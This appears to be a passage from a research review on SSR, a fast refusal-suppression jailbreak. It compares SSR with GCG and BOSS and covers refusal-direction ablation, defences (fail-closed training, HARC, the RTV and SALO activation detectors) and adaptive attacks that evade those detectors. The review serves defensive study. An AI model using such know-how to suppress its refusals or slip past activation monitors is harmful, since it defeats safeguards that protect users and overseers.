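Soft-GCG was less effective on larger models. On Google's Gemma 3 family, it removed refusal phrases from 58% of replies at 1 billion parameters, 34% at 4 billion and none at 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues say that larger models resist both activation-based and text-based attacks, but they ran only Soft-GCG on these models. Their computing power was also limited, and a longer search might have done better. IRIS, which uses the refusal direction, had a 58% success rate on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so this kind of attack can work on a model of that size.

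### Replication and repeated evaluation

A comparison in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* comes closest to replicating SSR. The paper ran two versions of SSR on Gemma 2 2b, but it used SSR's objective within its own search procedure and tested it on its own 22 requests. The comparison therefore tests the general approach rather than the published 84% success rate.

The same paper compares GCG with ActGCG, its own method for finding text that produces chosen activations. On Gemma 2 2b, ActGCG removed refusal phrases from 91% of replies, but a classifier judged only 27% to be successful jailbreaks. GCG scored 36% and 14%. On Qwen3 1.7b, GCG did better on both measures, with 50% against 41% by the classifier. The paper concludes that its activation target works about as well as GCG's fixed reply. With only 22 requests, the differences in classifier scores amount to two or three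 successes, and they are far smaller than the lead that Winninger and colleagues report for Probe-SSR.

Even an exact replication could give a different rate if the judge is inconsistent. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had a language model judge the same jailbreaks repeatedly. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, including a drop from 96% to 80% for one attack. The decline came entirely from randomness in the judge and disappeared when they set the judge to always give its most likely verdict. At the judge's most random setting, the ten-verdict rule lowered another attack's rate from 86% to 32%.

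Their target models included Llama 3.2 1b, but the four attacks they tested need no access to a model's internals and didn't include GCG or SSR. They describe the test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Winninger and colleagues made their models' replies repeatable by always choosing the most likely next token, but they don't report how random their judge was. A drop of 12 to 24 points would leave Probe-SSR well ahead of nanoGCG on the Llama models, but it would be larger than the gap between them on Qwen.

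### GCG variants in 2026

GCG has also improved since the SSR experiments, partly through careful tuning. *Claudini* (2026) compares many variants on five models, using a score where lower is better. Automatically tuning plain GCG's settings lowered its average score from 4.43 to 3.26, close to the 3.23 of a strong untuned variant. On Gemma 2 2b, the score fell only from 1.78 to 1.68, so better tuning might not have helped nanoGCG much on that model.

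*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made a larger change to the search. Its method, BOSS, runs several short searches and continues only the most promising ones, whereas GCG follows a single long search. BOSS gives extra weight to the requests that are hardest to jailbreak when choosing which searches to continue. On Llama 2 7b, it raised GCG's success rate from 44% to 79%. It also improved two newer variants, from 30% to 67% and from 64% to 83%. These rates are averages over three runs on 200 requests, with success determined by a classifier.

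BOSS cut GCG's search time from 471 to 195 minutes. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the staged search, but both versions make the same total number of updates, so the reason for the speedup is unclear.

The 195 minutes is longer than SSR takes, but it produces one text for use on many requests. Spread over the 200 test requests, it comes to about a minute each, which is within Probe-SSR's range of 0.1 to 4 minutes, though the comparison is loose because the models and hardware differ. SSR's speed advantage is clearest for an attacker with a few specific requests, and it may largely disappear for one who wants a single text that works on hundreds.

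## What the method offers attackers and defenders

A fast search for jailbreak text is useful only to an attacker who can only send the model text. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove the refusal direction from its activations or weights, as Arditi and colleagues did. Coalson and Hong (2026) measured the effect in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. With one direction removed, Gemma 2 2b gave harmful answers to 91% of 200 requests, up from 2%, and Llama 3 8B gave them to 92%. Probe-SSR scored 84% on Gemma 2 2b. The two tests used different requests and judges, but an attacker who controls the model has little reason to prefer SSR to the simpler edit.

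SSR matters more when a company serves an open model to the public. An attacker can download the same weights, use a private copy to find text that jailbreaks the model, and send that text to the service. Whether the text still works depends on how closely the copy matches what the company runs. The company may start the conversation with instructions that the attacker can't see, and may filter both requests and replies. Winninger and colleagues ran every experiment on a single GPU, using standard chat templates with at most a one-line instruction, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well SSR would work against a service with these protections.

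This attacker can also use older attacks. On Gemma 2 2b, Coalson and Hong found that AutoDAN worked on 89.5% of requests and GCG on 59.5%, far above nanoGCG's 20% per attempt in the SSR experiments. SSR may add little besides speed on that model. Llama 3 8B was harder to attack. GCG worked on 17.5% of requests, AutoDAN on 0%, and the best of six attacks on 23%. SSR would add most on models like this one, if its results on the 1b and 3b Llama models carry over to larger ones.

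An attacker can't search on a closed model's weights, so text found on another model must transfer to it. SSR text rarely does, but text from IRIS, which also suppresses the refusal direction, sometimes worked even on GPT-4o. The problem therefore seems to lie in SSR's design rather than in what it targets. Winninger and colleagues say that work under way may improve transfer. SSR as published poses a low risk to closed models, though the risk from this family of attacks is higher.

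### The case for and against publishing

Winninger and colleagues argue that fast jailbreaks speed up research, because when a success takes seconds instead of hours, researchers can produce many of them, study how they work inside the model and use the results to improve safety training. They also suggest that SSR may work so well because current safety training doesn't account for attacks of this kind.

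The same speed helps attackers. The experiments needed only 5 to 10 gigabytes of GPU memory, which many consumer graphics cards have, and the researchers released their code and datasets. Their paper has no section on ethics or disclosure.

Winninger wrote that a single attention head in Qwen 2.5 1.5b can undermine the model's safety training, but he declined to say which one. His claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that switching off one head made none of the tested models comply. Withholding the head's identity probably protects very little, because the model is already so easy to jailbreak.

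Chua and colleagues defend publication on narrower grounds. They acknowledge that a thorough account of how jailbreaks succeed could help someone design new ones aimed at the harm or refusal directions. They think the benefits outweigh this risk, because earlier work had already documented the directions and because defenders need to know what to protect. The first argument partly applies to SSR too, since the refusal direction, GCG and SCAV were all public before it. SSR mainly added speed and working code.

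Coalson and Hong also concede that describing how safety training fails can make it easier to bypass, but they consider openness essential for building safer models. They say they limit misuse by describing general structural weaknesses and not releasing new jailbreak techniques or vulnerabilities of particular models. The SSR release would not meet that standard.

The argument that releasing SSR leads to better defences would be stronger if defenders had used SSR to build or test something. Four defences from 2026 rely on the same internal signals, but their published evaluations don't include SSR. These defences show that research on refusal directions can help defenders, but not that releasing this attack helped them.

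### Training models to keep refusing

Coalson and Hong call ordinary chat models "fail-open", like a door that unlocks when the power goes out, because suppressing one direction is often enough to disable refusal. Their training method tries to build in several independent ways to refuse. In each round, it finds a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, removes that direction and all those found earlier, and then trains the model until it refuses again without them. The removal step is

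h′ = h − QQᵀh

where h is an activation and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. The result, h′, has no component along any of them. A second training term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones, so that it doesn't simply learn to refuse everything.

After ten rounds of training on Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model that Coalson and Hong trained by removing only the newest direction in each round, the same removal raised the share to 97%. The model trained with full removal must therefore refuse in some way that the ten directions don't capture. The last five directions were barely active on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction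 can represent.

Across five models and six attacks, attacks on models trained with the new method succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with about 28% for the undefended models. The best rival defence averaged 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but models trained with it answered fewer harmless prompts. After training with the new method, Gemma 2 9b answered 76% of 50 test prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, down from 100% before. Llama 3 8B also remained vulnerable to prefill attacks, which succeeded at least 83% of the time.

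Coalson and Hong reran three automated attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on each defended model, so the attacks could adjust to the new weights, but none was designed to counter the defence. GCG's success rate on Gemma 2 2b, one of the models in the SSR experiments, fell from 59.5% to 3%.

The most relevant evidence on SSR comes from tests that removed a refusal direction of the kind it uses from four defended models. The models then gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests. Removing a direction found by a stronger, gradient-based method still produced harmful answers to 17% of requests on Llama 3 8B. These results suggest that an attack on one direction would achieve little, but they don't establish that SSR would fail, because text can change many parts of an activation at once.

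HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, keeps the existing directions and ties them together. Because a jailbreak can suppress one signal and leave the other active, HARC trains the model so that both are active on every harmful prompt. It measures the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, p_harm and p_refusal, and applies a penalty when either falls below a chosen margin m:

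penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

If m were 0.3, a harmful prompt scoring 0.4 for harm and 0.1 for refusal would incur a penalty of 0.2, all of it because the refusal score is below m. Training penalizes any positive score on harmless prompts. The same rules apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because in some jailbreaks the harm becomes apparent only when the model starts writing.

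HARC lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Much of that improvement comes from ordinary refusal training, since fine-tuning on the same prompts without the coupling lowered the rates to 15.7% and 25.7%. The coupling made a bigger difference to needless refusals. On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from 11% to 24%, while HARC reduced them to 3.5%.

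HARC can only strengthen a signal that is already present. Requests disguised as code produce almost no signal, and HARC cut their success rate only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. It may also be less effective against SSR, which lowers the signal at the end of the prompt. HARC's training on replies might catch attacks that its training on prompts misses, but Chua and colleagues tested no gradient-based attack and no attacker who knew about HARC. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo the defence by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. HARC is therefore useful to a company that hosts a model, but offers little protection once people can modify their own copies.

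### Detecting attacks while the model runs

A host can also leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations. However, attackers can also target detectors that read activations. Derya and Sunar defeated an earlier one in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), so results against ordinary attacks are not enough to judge a detector.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how strongly a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. This gives a list of 15 numbers, f. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, RTV learns the average list μ for each group and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary together. It then computes the prompt's distance from each group:

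d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation from a group as large if it is unusual for that group. It flags a prompt whose pattern is far from both groups. An openly harmful request resembles other harmful requests, so RTV does not flag it, which is acceptable because the model should refuse it anyway. RTV needs no jailbreak examples for training.

RTV scored an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that had defeated the earlier detector, meaning that it ranked a random attack prompt above a random ordinary one about 99% of the time. It caught all 164 attack prompts when the threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of them when it was set to flag 1%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a burden in practice, because if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, it would produce about ten false alarms for each attack.

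Derya and Sunar then designed attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The strongest succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on the earlier detector. The test used roughly 100 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. RTV was weaker against some older attacks, detecting 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of those from PAIR, which uses a second language model to reword requests in natural language. All these tests used Llama 3 8B. SSR has a different objective from the attacks in the study and may leave a different pattern, so these results may not apply to it.

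In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SALO, a detector that looks at more than the end of the prompt, where SSR takes its readings. To find where refusal begins, they copied activations from a prompt about making a bomb into one about making a cake and checked which copies caused a refusal. Across 40 such pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word, and weaker by the last token. Text added after a request cannot alter those earlier activations, so a suffix may suppress the final refusal without removing its first signs.

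SALO passes the activations from a range of layers and all token positions to a small neural network that detects short local patterns and keeps the strongest match. When Hu and colleagues averaged the matches instead, detection of AutoDAN prompts on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100% to zero. They trained the network on about 5,500 ordinary and harmful prompts, after filtering out jailbreaks. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it caught 85–97% of GCG prompts, while a linear probe caught 64–83%. Both detectors used a threshold that flagged 10% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, so the false-alarm rate on everyday traffic should be lower.

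When an attacker who knew about SALO searched for text that would evade it, the detector still caught 84.3% of attempts, and 7% of attempts produced a harmful answer. In many of the attempts that escaped detection, the added text had turned the request into nonsense, a problem SSR shares. Hu and colleagues acknowledge an "arms race" between attacks and defences, but argue that the refusal signal is so closely tied to the harmful meaning that an attacker can't easily remove one without the other. Their evidence comes from one attack on a sample of requests, and that attack prioritised evasion over getting an answer, so an informed attacker might succeed more often than 7% of the time.

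The SALO detector's design most closely matches SSR attacks that add text after the request, though this remains a prediction. It also protects only hosted models, since people running their own copy can leave the detector out. That restriction matters less here because SSR adds most to an attacker's options against hosted open models.

### Auditing models from the inside

Developers can use attacks on internal signals to test their own models. *Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur et al., 2026) audited eight open models using two kinds of activation steering. Weak steering left the models refusing and very strong steering produced gibberish, so the researchers chose the intermediate strength that gave the most compliance on ten harmful queries, then tested it on 100 new ones. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied.

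| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 | 59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57 | 82 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1 | 67 |
| Phi-4 14B | 55 | 0 |

The two methods give very different results on several models. An auditor who used only Representation Engineering would have judged Phi-4 14B completely resistant, yet Universal Steering got it to comply with 55% of requests. The zeros for GPT-OSS-120B are stronger evidence of resistance because both methods failed, but they show only that the search found no steering strength that overcame refusal without producing gibberish, and another method might succeed.

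The compliance figures may also be too high. Agarwal and colleagues used Grok-4 both to write the queries and to judge the replies. Grok-4 counted one reply as compliance even though its instructions for counterfeiting money amounted to using fake money. They had tried GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, but both refused.

Agarwal and colleagues present steering as a tool for systematic safety audits but warn that attackers can use it too. Steering tests what happens when someone edits a running model, which is the right test for a developer deciding whether to release weights. A developer who plans to host the model also needs to know what text alone can do. SSR could help with this because its search takes only seconds or minutes on a small model, fast enough to test many requests and repeat the test after each round of safety training.
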